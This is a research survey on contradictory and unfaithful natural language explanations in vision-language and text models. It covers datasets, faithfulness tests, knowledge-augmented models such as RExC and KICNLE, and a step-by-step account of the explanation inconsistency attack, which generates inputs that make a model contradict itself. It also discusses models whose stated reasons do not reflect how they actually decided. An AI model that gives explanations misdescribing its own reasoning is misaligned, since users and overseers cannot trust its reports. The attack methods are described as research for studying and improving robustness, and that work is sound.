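# External Knowledge as a Defence Against Contradictory Explanations in Vision-Language Models

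## Models that explain their answers about images, and what counts as a contradiction

In visual question answering, a program receives an image and a question about it and returns an answer. By 2018 researchers were also training such programs to justify the answer in a sentence of ordinary language, called a natural language explanation or rationale. The extended task is called VQA-NLE (visual question answering with natural language explanations). These programs are vision-language models, a wider class of models that take images and text together as input. Small changes to the question or the image can lead such a model to give explanations that contradict each other. One proposed remedy is to add external knowledge, meaning information from outside the model, to its input before it answers. How much this can help depends on the kind of contradiction.

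### Explaining after the answer, or together with it

In *Multimodal Explanations*, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) asked their model "Is this a healthy meal?" about two different pictures. It answered no for one and mentioned a hot dog and toppings, and answered yes for the other and mentioned vegetables. Because the question is the same, an explanation that fits the question but ignores the picture will be wrong for one of them.

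In their model, PJ-X, one component chooses an answer, and a second then writes an explanation from the image, the question and that answer. Yeh, Wu and colleagues (2025, *Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE*) call this design post hoc and contrast it with self-rationalizing models, which produce the answer and explanation jointly. Sammani, Mukherjee and Deligiannis (2022, *NLX-GPT*) built a joint model, NLX-GPT, because they thought a separate explainer had no connection to the reasoning behind the answer. NLX-GPT writes a single string of the form "the answer is ... because ...", with each word depending on the ones before it.

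Sammani and colleagues say that this ties the explanation to the reasoning process, but the design doesn't support so strong a claim. The answer still comes first in the string, and the training objective only rewards the model for predicting the next word of a human-written text. It does not compare the explanation with the computation that led to the answer.

A model can also explain first and then answer. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) tried both orders on a text task in *e-SNLI*. Their answer-first model chose the right label 83.96% of the time, but in a sample they graded by hand, only 34.68% of the explanations accompanying right labels were correct. A model that explained first and derived the label from the explanation alone chose the right label 81.71% of the time, and 64.27% of its explanations accompanying right labels were correct. Part of this gain came from an added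 attention mechanism. Without it, 49.8% of the explanations were correct.

### The datasets

Models learn to explain from examples that people have written. Five collections recur in this research:

- VQA-X, by Park and colleagues, has about 33,000 question-answer pairs on 28,000 photographs, with explanations. They favoured questions that a person would need to be at least nine years old to answer.
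- A-OKVQA, which Schwenk, Khandelwal and colleagues (2022), in *A-OKVQA*, introduced, has 24,903 questions that call for commonsense or world knowledge beyond the picture, with three rationales each.
- VCR (Visual Commonsense Reasoning), from *From Recognition to Cognition* (2018), has 290,000 multiple-choice questions on film scenes. The model picks an answer and then picks a rationale from four candidates.
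- e-SNLI contains only text. Each of its roughly 570,000 items pairs a premise with a hypothesis; the label says whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open, and an explanation says why.
- e-SNLI-VE, by Kayser, Camburu and colleagues (2021), in *e-ViL*, puts a photograph in the place of the premise and has over 430,000 items.

The human explanations are imperfect. When Kayser and colleagues had people check samples, the explanation justified the answer at least weakly in 91.4% of cases for VQA-X, 87.9% for VCR and 82.8% for e-SNLI-VE. Kayser and colleagues also criticise many VQA-X explanations for being guessable without the image. For example, "riding a wave on a surfboard" is easy to guess from the answer "surfing".

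### Inconsistent explanations

*Make Up Your Mind!* (Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues, 2019) defines two explanations as inconsistent if they give contradictory arguments about the instances and predictions they are meant to explain. Later work adopted this definition. The paper also presents an automatic search for inconsistent explanations. In its example, a model answers two questions about the same image. Asked "Is there an animal in the image?", it answers yes, "Because there is a dog in the image." Asked "Can you see a Husky in the image?", it answers no, "Because there is no dog in the image."

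The two sentences contradict each other only because they describe the same image. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues therefore split an input into a context part, which stays fixed, and a variable part, which an attacker may change. Here the image is the context and the question is the variable part. Other pairs, such as "A woman is a person" and "A woman is not a person", contradict each other whatever the input.

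Explanations can differ without contradicting each other. Kayser and colleagues point out that a girl's big smile and her team's goal can both explain the answer "yes" to "Is the girl happy?" Work on images has not always used "contradiction" in this strict sense. Yeh and colleagues call two of a model's answers about a picture of a woman skiing in goggles contradictory. Its answer to "Why is the woman wearing goggles?" was that they protect her eyes, but when "using" replaced "wearing", its answer was "to photograph because the woman is using a camera". The second answer is plainly bad, but a woman can wear goggles and use a camera at once, so the pair would arguably not qualify under the 2019 definition.

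### Four things that can disagree

An explanation can contradict another explanation, but it can also fail to support its own answer. Yeh and colleagues report a model that answered yes to "Is this room neat?" and explained, "There is a toilet and a sink." That may well be true, but it is no reason to call the room neat. When Kayser and colleagues asked raters to mark shortcomings in explanations, the raters most often marked insufficient justification, in 23.1% to 26.4% of explanations depending on the model.

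An explanation can also contradict the image. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a photograph taken in the afternoon for which a model answered "noon", citing a clock on a building and shadows that supposedly put the sun at its peak. The explanation supports the answer very well, and someone who could not see the photograph would have little reason to doubt it. To catch such cases, the paper uses a language model to turn the explanation into yes-or-no questions about visible details, which a vision-language model then answers from the image. The score is the share of yes answers, and the noon explanation received 0.50. In the older comparison by Kayser and colleagues, raters marked between 15.9% and 25.0% of explanations as untrue to the image.

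Finally, an explanation can misdescribe how the model arrived at its answer. How far an explanation reflects that process is usually called its faithfulness. An explanation can be true of the image and a good reason for the answer without being what led the model to that answer. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, test for this by editing the picture. If a model cites a yellow traffic light, they turn the light green, ask the same question again, and check whether both the answer and the explanation change accordingly. Over 120 questions, the average score, out of 1, ranged from 0.435 for Llama 3.2 Vision to 0.674 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The scores depend a good deal on which language model picks out the cited details and grades the replies. With a different one, Gemini's score dropped from 0.674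 to 0.555.

*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) likewise scores a rationale separately on how well it fits the decision, how well it is grounded in the image, and how sensitive the decision is to it. It does not compare two explanations with each other.

### Unfaithful or faulty

Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues argue that a contradictory pair still shows, without anyone looking inside the model, that its decision process was faulty, at least one explanation was unfaithful, or both. If both explanations in the dog example are faithful, the model answered one question on the ground that the image contains a dog and the other on the ground that it contains none. One of those grounds is false, so the model used a faulty decision process at least once. If the model instead decided soundly both times, at least one of the explanations does not describe how it decided.

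Two different errors could produce exactly the same pair of outputs. The model may have detected the dog when processing the first question but missed it when processing the second, in which case both explanations are faithful and the error is in detection. Or it may have detected the dog both times, correctly answered "no" to the second question because the dog is a poodle, and then generated a false explanation.

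Anyone repairing a system that contradicts itself needs to know whether its decision was wrong or only its explanation. Jang, Majumder and colleagues (2023), in *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!*, imagine a self-driving car that stops and, when its passenger words the same question in two ways, answers once that the light is red and once that it is green. The car may have been wrong to stop, or it may have stopped correctly and described the light wrongly. The same uncertainty applies to any defence that adds knowledge. If the contradictions disappear, the knowledge may have improved the decision or only the explanation.

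Nor does the absence of contradictions show that explanations are true. A model that replied "there is no dog" to every question about a photograph of a dog would be perfectly consistent. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, make a related point about faithfulness. Most tests of it edit the input and check whether answer and explanation still fit together. A model could pass while it computes its answers in one way and its explanations in another, so they regard such self-consistency as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. When they ran the existing tests on 11 open language models and five tasks, the verdicts differed widely. (Agreement between explanations for two different questions is not even necessary, as the overlooked dog shows: two faithful explanations can contradict each other.)

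The problem was still open in 2026. Researchers can't observe the decision process directly, so they rely on proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that conclusions from these proxies can vary across tasks and models. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) also uses a behavioural test, which edits an explanation until it supports a different answer, gives it back to the model with the original question, and counts the explanation as faithful if the model switches to that answer.

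### Where external knowledge comes from

The oldest kind of source in this research is a graph of knowledge triplets, which are facts stored as subject, relation and object, such as (dog, IsA, animal). Jang and colleagues used ConceptNet, a public graph of commonsense triplets. A program looks up words from the input in the graph and retrieves any facts attached to them. ConceptNet records that a dog is distinct from a cat but has no such entry for dog and bird.

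Text collections, especially Wikipedia, cover facts about particular people and places. Schwenk and colleagues describe an earlier dataset, KVQA, in which most questions require a system to recognise a named person and then retrieve information about them from Wikipedia.

Other researchers generate the knowledge instead of looking it up. COMET and VisualCOMET are models trained to produce commonsense statements, from text and from images respectively. Majumder, Camburu and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations*, preferred them partly because a generator produces a statement even when a lookup would find nothing. However, a generated statement has no stored entry to check it against. The same is true of statements from general language models, which Yeh and colleagues used. For the question about the neat room, GPT-4o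 supplied the statement that cleanliness is "determined by the absence of dirt, dust, or clutter".

All of these sources provide mainly general facts, which limits the contradictions they can address. A triplet stating that a woman is a person is directly relevant when a model denies it. Jang and colleagues observed that the contradictions they found in text models usually went against common sense, which supports using external knowledge with those models. But ConceptNet does not record whether a given photograph contains a dog, and GPT-4o could not determine this from the question alone.

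### How researchers score explanations

Most papers on VQA-NLE report reference-overlap metrics, which compare a generated explanation with one or more human-written explanations for the same item. BLEU counts shared runs of words, from single words (BLEU-1) up to runs of four (BLEU-4). METEOR, ROUGE-L, CIDEr and SPICE make the comparison in other ways, and BERTScore compares the vectors that a language model assigns to the words.

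Word overlap is a poor guide to meaning. If the human reference is "There is a dog in the image" and the model's output is "There is no dog in the image", six of the seven words match, as do four of the six neighbouring pairs, two of the five runs of three and one of the four runs of four. BLEU-4 is the geometric mean of these shares, about 0.49, which is higher than the 0.285 that NLX-GPT scored on VQA-X over explanations of correct answers. The two explanations of the happy girl, the smile and the goal, share no pair of neighbouring words, although both are good.

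In two studies, automatic scores were poor measures of an explanation's quality. In e-SNLI, human explanations matched each other with a BLEU score of 22.51 out of 100. The answer-first model's explanations matched them almost as well, at 22.40, though only about a third were correct. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues concluded that BLEU was unreliable for their task. Kayser and colleagues compared ten automatic scores with human ratings of 3,566 explanations. BERTScore had the highest correlation with the ratings, at 0.293, where 1 would be perfect agreement. METEOR's was 0.288 and BLEU-4's was 0.216.

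The e-ViL rating is an alternative that uses human judgement. An annotator first answers the question about the image, then reads the model's explanation and says whether it justifies the answer: no, weak no, weak yes or yes. These count as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the score is the average over three annotators. It includes only explanations of correct answers. Many papers apply the same restriction to overlap metrics and call the result "filtered".

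Neither method counts contradictions, because both judge each explanation by itself. Filtering can even hide them. When rewording a question changes the model's answer from a correct yes to a wrong no, filtering removes the explanation for the no, so only one of the two contradictory explanations is scored.

Jang and colleagues compare e-ViL ratings with the success rate, the share of test instances for which an attack finds at least one contradictory explanation. On a set of text-only commonsense questions, WT5-base had a better rating than CAGE (0.55 against 0.43) but also a higher success rate (0.95% against 0.42%). These rates rest on few contradictions, with only 13 in total for WT5-base. On e-SNLI, the better-rated model, NILE, had the lower success rate, 3.13% against 12.88% for WT5-base.

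## The first automatic search for contradictory explanations, 2019–2020

A contradiction can be seen only after the model is given both of the inputs that produce it, and the second may not be in any dataset. In *Make Up Your Mind!*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) automated the search for that second input. Their program takes an explanation that a model has given, writes sentences that contradict it, and looks for an input that makes the model produce one of them. Jang and colleagues later named the method eIA, for explanation Inconsistency Attack. In machine learning, an attack is a deliberate attempt to find inputs on which a model fails.

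The target was the explanation-first model from e-SNLI, a recurrent network, which is an older design that processes a sentence one word at a time. One part of the model writes the explanation, and a second part picks the label from that explanation alone. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues could split the model this way because e-SNLI explanations nearly always reveal the label. The second part picked the right label 96.83% of the time.

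### One example, step by step

In one of the paper's examples, the premise describes someone in a jacket snowboarding in midair, and the hypothesis is "A guy is outside in the snow." The model labels this an entailment and explains, "Snowboarding is done outside." The attack then runs as follows:

1. Split the input into its context part, here the premise, and its variable part, here the hypothesis.
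2. Train a second model to run the first one backwards. This reverse model, RevExpl, receives a premise and an explanation and produces a hypothesis to go with them. One round of training serves for all the examples.
3. Write sentences that contradict the explanation. One of them is "Snowboarding is not done outside."
4. Give RevExpl the premise and that sentence. It proposes the hypothesis "The guy is outside."
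5. Give the original model the premise and the new hypothesis. It labels them a contradiction and explains, "Snowboarding is not done outside."
6. Check whether this explanation is on the list from step 3. It is, so the program records a pair of inconsistent explanations.

The new hypothesis is slightly less specific than the old one, and the premise supports it at least as well. But the model reversed both its explanation and its label.

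RevExpl has the same architecture as the model it inverts. On the test set, it reproduced the original hypothesis word for word in 32.78% of cases. Frequent errors are acceptable because step 5 tries every proposal on the real model, so a bad one only wastes a query.

Since the label depends only on the explanation, a contradictory explanation will usually come with a different label. Because this model writes the explanation before it picks a label, it can't have chosen a sound answer first and misdescribed its reasons afterwards. Even so, the part that picks the label may be responding to the words "is not" rather than to any claim about snowboarding. Camburu's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), which retells the experiment, leaves open whether the contradictions come from unfaithful explanations or from faulty decisions.

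### How the program writes contradictions

Step 3 uses two rules. The first deletes "not" or "n't" from the explanation. If the explanation contains several, the program deletes one at a time and keeps each resulting sentence. It never inserts a "not", because the result might be ungrammatical.

"Snowboarding is done outside" contains no negation to delete, so the program has to contradict it with the second rule, which uses stock phrases. The people who wrote the e-SNLI explanations often justified an entailment with "X implies Y" or "X is Y", a contradiction with "X is not Y" or "One cannot X and Y simultaneously", and a neutral pair with "Just because X doesn't mean Y". Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues listed about ten such templates by hand for each label. The program matches an explanation to a template, extracts X and Y, and inserts them into the templates of the other two labels.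 Here X is "snowboarding" and Y is "done outside", so "X is not Y" gives "Snowboarding is not done outside".

Some of the results are clumsy, such as "Eat implies sleep" from "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously." This does little harm, because RevExpl was trained on well-formed hypotheses and tends to write well-formed ones even when the explanation it receives is garbled. The program skipped the 2.6% of explanations in the test set that contained no negation and matched no template.

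The dataset suited the method unusually well. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues had asked annotators for explanations that make sense without the premise and hypothesis, such as "Anyone can knit, not just women." They also had annotators redo the 11% that did little more than paste the premise or hypothesis into a template. Many of the explanations a model learns from this data are short general statements in a few recurring forms, like "A dog is an animal."

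Swapping templates does not always create a contradiction, although the paper argues that it does, since the three labels exclude one another. For example, "Dogs are not cats" fits a contradiction template and "Not all dogs are cats" fits a neutral one, but both sentences are true. For the 2019 version of the paper, the researchers checked 100 detected pairs by hand and judged 85 to be real contradictions. One of the false alarms they print ends with the explanation "Not all female have a horse."

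### Why the new input can be very different

Most attacks on language models at the time made a small change to the input, such as a misspelling or a paraphrase, and looked for a change in the answer. The change had to preserve the input's meaning, because otherwise a different answer might well be correct.

An attack on explanations doesn't need hypotheses that resemble each other, because two contradictory explanations can't both be right, whichever hypotheses led to them. The new hypothesis only has to be a realistic input for the task. One premise in the paper describes a biker riding through a forest. Given the hypothesis "Man riding motorcycle on highway", the model generated the explanation "Biker and man are different." Given "A man rides his bike through the forest", it generated "A biker is a man."

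In another respect the task is harder than usual, because the model's output must exactly match a whole sentence chosen in advance. Cheng and colleagues (2018) had earlier attacked summarising models, but only tried to make certain words appear somewhere in the output. They succeeded 99% of the time with one required word and 37% of the time with three. Other methods tried many small edits to an input. RevExpl avoids that search by proposing a complete hypothesis directly.

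### Results on e-SNLI

In the version of their paper published in July 2020, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2020) report running the attack on the 9,824 test instances of e-SNLI. It found 1,044 pairs of inconsistent explanations, of which 540 were distinct. On average, 1.93 different hypotheses led to the same pair.

The program can generate unrealistic hypotheses, so the researchers read a random sample of 100 distinct pairs and judged the hypothesis realistic in 82. Most of the rest repeated a word, as in "A kid is riding a helmet with a helmet on training." Applying the 82% to all 540 pairs gives about 443, and dividing that by the 9,824 test instances gives the reported success rate of 4.51%. This rate is based on distinct pairs, and one instance can produce several, so it is not quite the share of instances on which the attack succeeded. Jang and colleagues later counted instances,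 so their rates are not directly comparable.

The figure of 443 is also approximate. The sample of 100 has a margin of error of seven or eight percentage points either way, which puts the count between about 400 and 480. The two versions of the paper also make different corrections, and neither makes both. In 2019 the researchers started from 541 distinct pairs and discounted false contradictions, which left about 460 pairs, or 4.68%. In 2020 they discounted unrealistic hypotheses instead. The 2019 version also reports that 81 of 100 generated hypotheses were valid sentences. If the two kinds of error are independent, applying both corrections to the 541 pairs leaves roughly 370, or 3.8%.

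These numbers are now mainly of historical interest because they come from one 2018 recurrent model on one text dataset. They don't measure how often present-day models contradict themselves. The search did show that a model trained on about 570,000 human explanations could still deny that a family is a group of people, and that a fairly crude program could find such cases without anyone reading through the outputs.

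### Looking for contradictions by hand

The researchers also looked for contradictions by reading the explanations themselves, and found none. They started with the first 50 test instances, but these dealt with unrelated things, so they then grouped explanations by a shared word, choosing words on which the attack had already succeeded. "Woman" appeared in the explanations for 1,150 instances, of which they read a random 20. "Snowboarding" appeared in 16. "Prisoner" appeared in only one, so there was nothing to compare it with.

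Finally, they tried hypotheses that other researchers had written to confuse models about labels. Given the premise "A bird is above water" and the hypothesis "A swan is above water", the model generated the explanation that not all birds are swans. When the two sentences were swapped, it generated the explanation that a swan is a bird. Its explanations about children and toddlers were equally sensible.

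The scans were small, and Camburu does not regard them as a proper baseline for the attack. Someone reading a dataset can only find contradictions among its existing inputs, whereas the attack writes new inputs. But the scans suggest that this model seldom contradicted itself on ordinary inputs. The 4.51% comes from a program searching for failures, and a user asking normal questions would probably have seen far fewer contradictions.

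### What the attack misses

The final check accepts an explanation only if it matches a sentence on the list exactly. If the model had generated "Nobody can snowboard outdoors", the program would have recorded nothing. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues thought they had probably missed many contradictions because of trivial differences in wording. The thesis suggests training a model to recognise contradictory pairs instead.

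The templates also limit the method, since every new dataset needs its own. The paper gives a few ideas for other tasks, such as swapping "green light" and "red light" in a self-driving car's explanations, but the researchers built and tested a list only for e-SNLI. Jang and colleagues objected to the manual work and to the kinds of contradiction the rules leave out, such as replacing a word with its opposite. They also found the attack very slow, taking ten days on WT5-base, a later text model, and generating 24 million candidate contradictions for e-SNLI, of which 384 succeeded. Their own attack, which takes opposites from ConceptNet, was much faster.

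The researchers never ran the attack on images, which is the most important gap for visual question answering. They introduced the problem in the 2020 paper with the example of the dog and the husky, but measured contradictions only in text. In principle, the same steps would work on images, with a reverse model that generates a question from an image and an explanation. Camburu (2022) illustrates such a case, without an experiment, in *Neural Networks with Natural Language Explanations*, the slides for a talk. A model answers yes to a question about an animal "because dogs are animals", and the attack looks for a question that makes it say that dogs are not animals. As late as 2025, Yeh and colleagues described the few earlier studies of consistency in explanations as mainly concerned with text, and presented their own attack as the first aimed at VQA-NLE.

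The e-SNLI rules would also have needed rewriting, because they could miss the paper's motivating example, the contradiction between "There is a dog in the image" and "There is no dog in the image." The first sentence contains no "not" to delete, and the template "X is not Y" turns it into "There is not a dog in the image," which does not exactly match the second.

In the same slides, Camburu attributes the contradictions mostly to a lack of common sense. The published examples largely fit this diagnosis. For example, the model denies that snowboarding is done outside and says that a woman is "not necessarily female". But the slides include no count of such cases, and the search was much better at finding denials of general facts than contradictions about what a picture shows. This is because it relied on templates and exact matching, which work best on short general statements, whereas a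 model can describe a particular scene in many different ways.

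## Commonsense knowledge enters visual explanation models, 2020–2024

While Camburu and her co-authors were tracing contradictions to a lack of common sense, other researchers were already adding commonsense knowledge to models that explain answers about images. They wanted more convincing explanations and, later, more accurate answers. They did not attack their models, so their results don't show whether knowledge prevents contradictions, but they do show how it can be added to such a model and how much effect it has.

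### Guessing what came before and what people intend

One picture in VCR shows a restaurant customer pointing at another customer. The correct answer to "why?" is that he is telling the waitress who ordered the pancakes. To explain this, a model has to recognise the people and the pancakes, and also infer that the waitress is delivering food and doesn't know whose it is. Marasović, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020), in *Natural Language Rationales with Full-Stack Visual Reasoning*, used separate programs for these tasks. An object detector listed the things in the picture. Another program produced a semantic frame, which names the main activity and each participant's role. VisualCOMET predicted what happened before and after the scene and what the people intended.

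Their system, Rationale VT Transformer, gave the language model GPT-2 the question, the correct answer and one of these descriptions at a time, and GPT-2 wrote the explanation. Because the system received the correct answer, added knowledge could improve only the explanation.

Crowdworkers then judged whether each explanation supported the answer, given the image. On 244 VCR questions, GPT-2 scored 53.14% without information about the image and 60.93% with VisualCOMET's guesses added as text. Human explanations scored 87.16%. With the guesses, the share of ratings in which crowdworkers found no details foreign to the image also rose, from 61.07% to 70.22%.

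The same guesses had mixed results on an earlier version of e-SNLI-VE. They raised the score from 46.85% to 53.75% when the hypothesis contradicted the photograph, but lowered it from 46.76% to 29.26% when the photograph entailed the hypothesis. Object lists and semantic frames also lowered the entailment score, though by less. Marasović and colleagues suspect the dataset is the cause. People wrote its explanations for captions that were later replaced with photographs, so an explanation might depend on the word "jumping" in a caption the model never sees. VisualCOMET may also have had an advantage on VCR because it was trained on film scenes, which also make up VCR.

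### RExC: from selected parts to an answer

Majumder, Camburu and colleagues cited the search for contradictions as evidence that generated explanations lack background knowledge. In their framework, RExC, such knowledge can affect the answer as well as the explanation.

RExC first selects the parts of the input that seem decisive, such as a few words of the question and a few patches of the image. It then queries a commonsense generator about each part, using VisualCOMET for patches and a version of COMET for words. The generator returns a large pool of short statements, called snippets, and a second selector keeps the relevant ones. GPT-2 writes an explanation from these snippets and the input, and a final layer then chooses the answer.

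In one VCR question about where two people are, RExC kept the snippets "Hospital room has hospital beds" and "Hospital has nurses", generated the explanation "There are hospital beds and nurses in the room", and answered that they were in a hospital room. The best earlier model justified the same answer with "They are patients in the room", which more or less assumes the answer it should explain.

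In another example, to answer that one person is guarding another, a model has to detect that the first person is holding a weapon and use the fact that people carry weapons for protection. The generator can supply that fact, but the model still has to detect the weapon in the picture.

RExC keeps the snippets as vectors so that training can adjust the selectors, the explanation generator and the final layer together. The knowledge generator stays fixed because updating it brought very little improvement. RExC can also turn the selected snippets into words and show them to a user as further evidence.

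RExC's final layer receives both the input and the explanation, whereas the explanation-first model from e-SNLI chose its label from the explanation alone. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) had already given a good reason to include the input. On e-SNLI, a model that saw only human-written explanations chose the right label 97.67% of the time. On CoS-E, a set of multiple-choice commonsense questions, a model that saw the explanation and the answer choices was right only 68.63% of the time. Adding the question raised this to 80.84%, because many good explanations make little sense without it. However, RExC's final layer could, in principle, ignore the explanation and answer directly from the input.

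### Why the training loss penalises selection

The training data did not mark which parts or snippets RExC should select. It learned from human explanations and correct answers only. A selector with no other guidance has little reason to leave anything out, so Majumder and colleagues added penalties to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. For the selection of input parts, the loss is:

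loss = −E + λ₀ · Σ zᵢ + λ₁ · Σ |zᵢ − zᵢ₊₁|

Here E reflects how well the model predicts the human explanations and the correct answers. It is a lower bound on the log-likelihood, because the exact value would require summing over every possible selection. Each zᵢ lies between 0 and 1, and RExC selects part i when zᵢ equals 1. Gradients can't pass through a hard yes-or-no choice, so RExC draws each zᵢ from a distribution that can produce exact zeros and ones but still lets gradients through.

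The penalty with weight λ₀ grows with the number of selected parts, which keeps the selection short. The penalty with weight λ₁ grows each time the selection starts or stops between neighbouring parts, which keeps it in one piece. The researchers set both weights to 1. In a phrase of four words, selecting the first two gives a total penalty of 2 + 1 = 3, while selecting the first and third gives 2 + 3 = 5.

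Unbroken selections matter because RExC sends each one to the generator as a single query. In an example about cyclists, the query "bicycle race" returned the snippet that a bicycle race requires bikes. Separate queries for "bicycle" and "race" could easily have returned facts about shops and running tracks.

Snippet selection has its own penalty, with weight 0.9, on the number of snippets kept. Without it, the explanation generator might receive nearly the whole pool, including irrelevant snippets.

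### What the knowledge contributed and what the selection contributed

In an ablation study, Majumder and colleagues removed components from RExC one at a time. They also built a version that looks up its knowledge instead of generating it. They reported human ratings as e-ViL scores, scaled from 0 to 100, for 250 correctly answered examples per model and dataset.

| Version of RExC | e-SNLI-VE accuracy (%) | e-SNLI-VE e-ViL | VCR accuracy (%) | VCR e-ViL |
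|---|---|---|---|---|
| No knowledge, no part selection | 79.4 | 75.5 | 69.8 | 75.1 |
| Knowledge, no part selection | 79.7 | 76.5 | 74.5 | 76.3 |
| Part selection, all snippets kept | 79.5 | 79.9 | 78.6 | 79.9 |
| Full model | 80.8 | 81.8 | 79.5 | 80.9 |
| Full model with lookup | 78.9 | 78.3 | 78.9 | 78.4 |

The full model was 1.4 points more accurate on e-SNLI-VE and 9.7 points more accurate on VCR than the version without knowledge or part selection. Its explanations were rated 6.3 and 5.8 points higher, respectively, but still well below human explanations, which were rated 90.6 and 95.8.

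Adding knowledge without part selection raised ratings by only 1.0 point on e-SNLI-VE and 1.2 on VCR. Part selection added another 5.3 and 4.6 points. A plausible reason is that a generator queried about everything in a scene returns mostly statements irrelevant to the question. The contributions to accuracy on VCR were more even, with knowledge adding 4.7 points and part selection 5.0.

Filtering the snippets mattered less for the explanations. Keeping all of them lowered the ratings by 1.9 points on e-SNLI-VE and 1.0 on VCR, but it removed nearly all of the accuracy gain on e-SNLI-VE.

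The ablations don't include a version that selects parts of the input but uses no knowledge. Focusing on the decisive parts might well help a model by itself, so some of the apparent benefit of knowledge may come from selection.

The ratings raise another difficulty. Majumder and colleagues trained a variant, RExC-ZS, without any human explanations, and it simply presented its selected snippets as the explanation. Raters gave these 79.8 on e-SNLI-VE and 78.9 on VCR. The best earlier model, e-UG, had learned from human explanations and scored only 75.6 and 75.1. Raters evidently accept bare commonsense statements as justifications. But "Hospital has nurses" is true whatever the photograph shows, so a good rating is weak evidence that the model read the photograph correctly. (Length does not seem to explain the ratings. Its correlation with them was 0.14 on e-SNLI-VE and 0.20 on VCR.)

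To check whether RExC's answers depend on the snippets, the researchers removed the selected ones and retrained the model. Accuracy dropped by 27 percentage points on e-SNLI-VE and 35 on VCR, while removing random snippets lowered it by only 10 and 9 points. The selected snippets therefore seem to matter a good deal to the answers. The size of the drop is puzzling, though, because the version of RExC with neither knowledge nor part selection lost less than 10 points on VCR.

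### When a lookup finds nothing

The lookup version takes its snippets from ConceptNet and from Visual Commonsense Graphs, a collection of inferences about film scenes. It did worse than the generator on both visual datasets and all three text datasets. On e-SNLI-VE, it was less accurate than the version without knowledge, although raters still preferred its explanations.

Majumder and colleagues had expected this because of what they call the no-hit issue, where a knowledge store has nothing to return for an input. This happened with ConceptNet for 23% of the instances in the text-only e-SNLI dataset.

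Empty results are probably only part of the problem. On ComVE, a text task in which the model picks the sentence that defies common sense, the lookup version's explanations received an e-ViL score of 62.2, against 66.6 for the version without knowledge. Empty results alone should have left the two scores about equal, so the lower score suggests that some of the retrieved facts made the explanations worse. Researchers compared generated and retrieved knowledge again in 2025, using newer sources of both kinds.

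The no-hit problem limits how well external knowledge can defend against contradictions. If the store has no entry on the relevant subject, the model has no more information during an attack than it would without the store. Jang and colleagues nonetheless chose ConceptNet a year later when they tried to defend text models.

### Why surviving random noise is not surviving an attacker

Majumder and colleagues also tested how RExC handles degraded information. They added zero-mean Gaussian noise to the vectors representing the input and, in a separate run, to those representing the selected snippets, and gradually increased the noise's variance.

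They took this test from Wiegreffe and colleagues, who had designed it to study faithfulness. If a model derives its answer and its explanation from the same information, both should degrade at roughly the same level of noise. If the answers became erratic while the explanations stayed as informative as before, the explanations would be unlikely to describe how the model reached its answers. The researchers measured how informative an explanation is by its simulatability, the difference between how often a predictor finds the right answer with the explanation and without it.

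RExC passed the noise test. On e-SNLI, its answers and explanations both held up at low noise and deteriorated sharply when the variance reached 25, and the other datasets showed similar patterns. Passing is necessary for faithfulness but does not prove it. The result is also not very surprising, because RExC's final layer takes the explanation's vectors as input, which links answers to explanations by design.

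The result is not evidence of resistance to attack. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, compared random noise with deliberate attacks on programs that sort images into categories. For ResNet50, a widely used program, small deliberate changes altered the category of 94.2% of the images. The researchers then made 2,000 random changes to each of these vulnerable images, up to ten times as large as the smallest successful attack. For 97.5% of them, none of the random changes altered the category.

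An image is a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value, here 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 dimensions. Suppose that the boundary where the category changes is a flat surface at distance ε from that point. An attacker who moves the image straight towards the boundary needs a step of length ε to reach it. A random step of length 10ε is spread over all 150,528 dimensions, so its component towards the boundary is typically only about 10ε/√150,528, or 0.026ε. The image therefore stays far from the boundary, even though the step was ten times as long.

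Sutton and colleagues prove that the chance of crossing a flat decision boundary at random shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) had earlier related robustness against random noise to robustness against the worst possible change, including for classifiers with curved boundaries. In Sutton and colleagues' experiments, training on noisy images did not significantly reduce vulnerability to attack, and it made the classifier considerably less accurate.

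These percentages don't carry over to RExC, because an attack on explanations changes words rather than pixel values. The e-SNLI model did show a similar contrast, though. Reading samples of its explanations turned up no contradictions, while the directed search found many. The noise that Majumder and colleagues added to the snippets was also undirected. It blurred the facts RExC had selected, which is different from replacing one of them with a fluent, relevant and false statement.

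### KICNLE: making the answer and the explanation agree

By 2024 consistency had become a goal, although in a narrower sense than avoiding contradictory explanations. *Knowledge-Augmented Visual Question Answering With Natural Language Explanation* (2024) introduced the model KICNLE (knowledge-based iterative consensus VQA-NLE). Its designers argued that existing models often gave explanations that did not fit their answers, because the models ignored how answers and explanations influence each other.

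KICNLE drafts an answer, uses it to write an explanation, then uses that explanation to guide a new answer, and repeats the cycle. A retrieval module supplies candidate knowledge to guide the writing. According to Baby and Koshy (2025), in *Exploring Advanced Techniques for Visual Question Answering*, the module searches ConceptNet for entries relevant to both the image and the question.

Baby and Koshy report that KICNLE's accuracy was 3.65 points higher than NLX-GPT's on VQA-X and 3.92 points higher on A-OKVQA. In the ablation they describe, removing the retrieval module lowered the CIDEr score by 10.46 points, a large drop given that NLX-GPT scores about 110 on VQA-X. But CIDEr measures overlap with human-written explanations, so the drop doesn't show whether the retrieved knowledge made the explanations truer or only closer in wording to the references.

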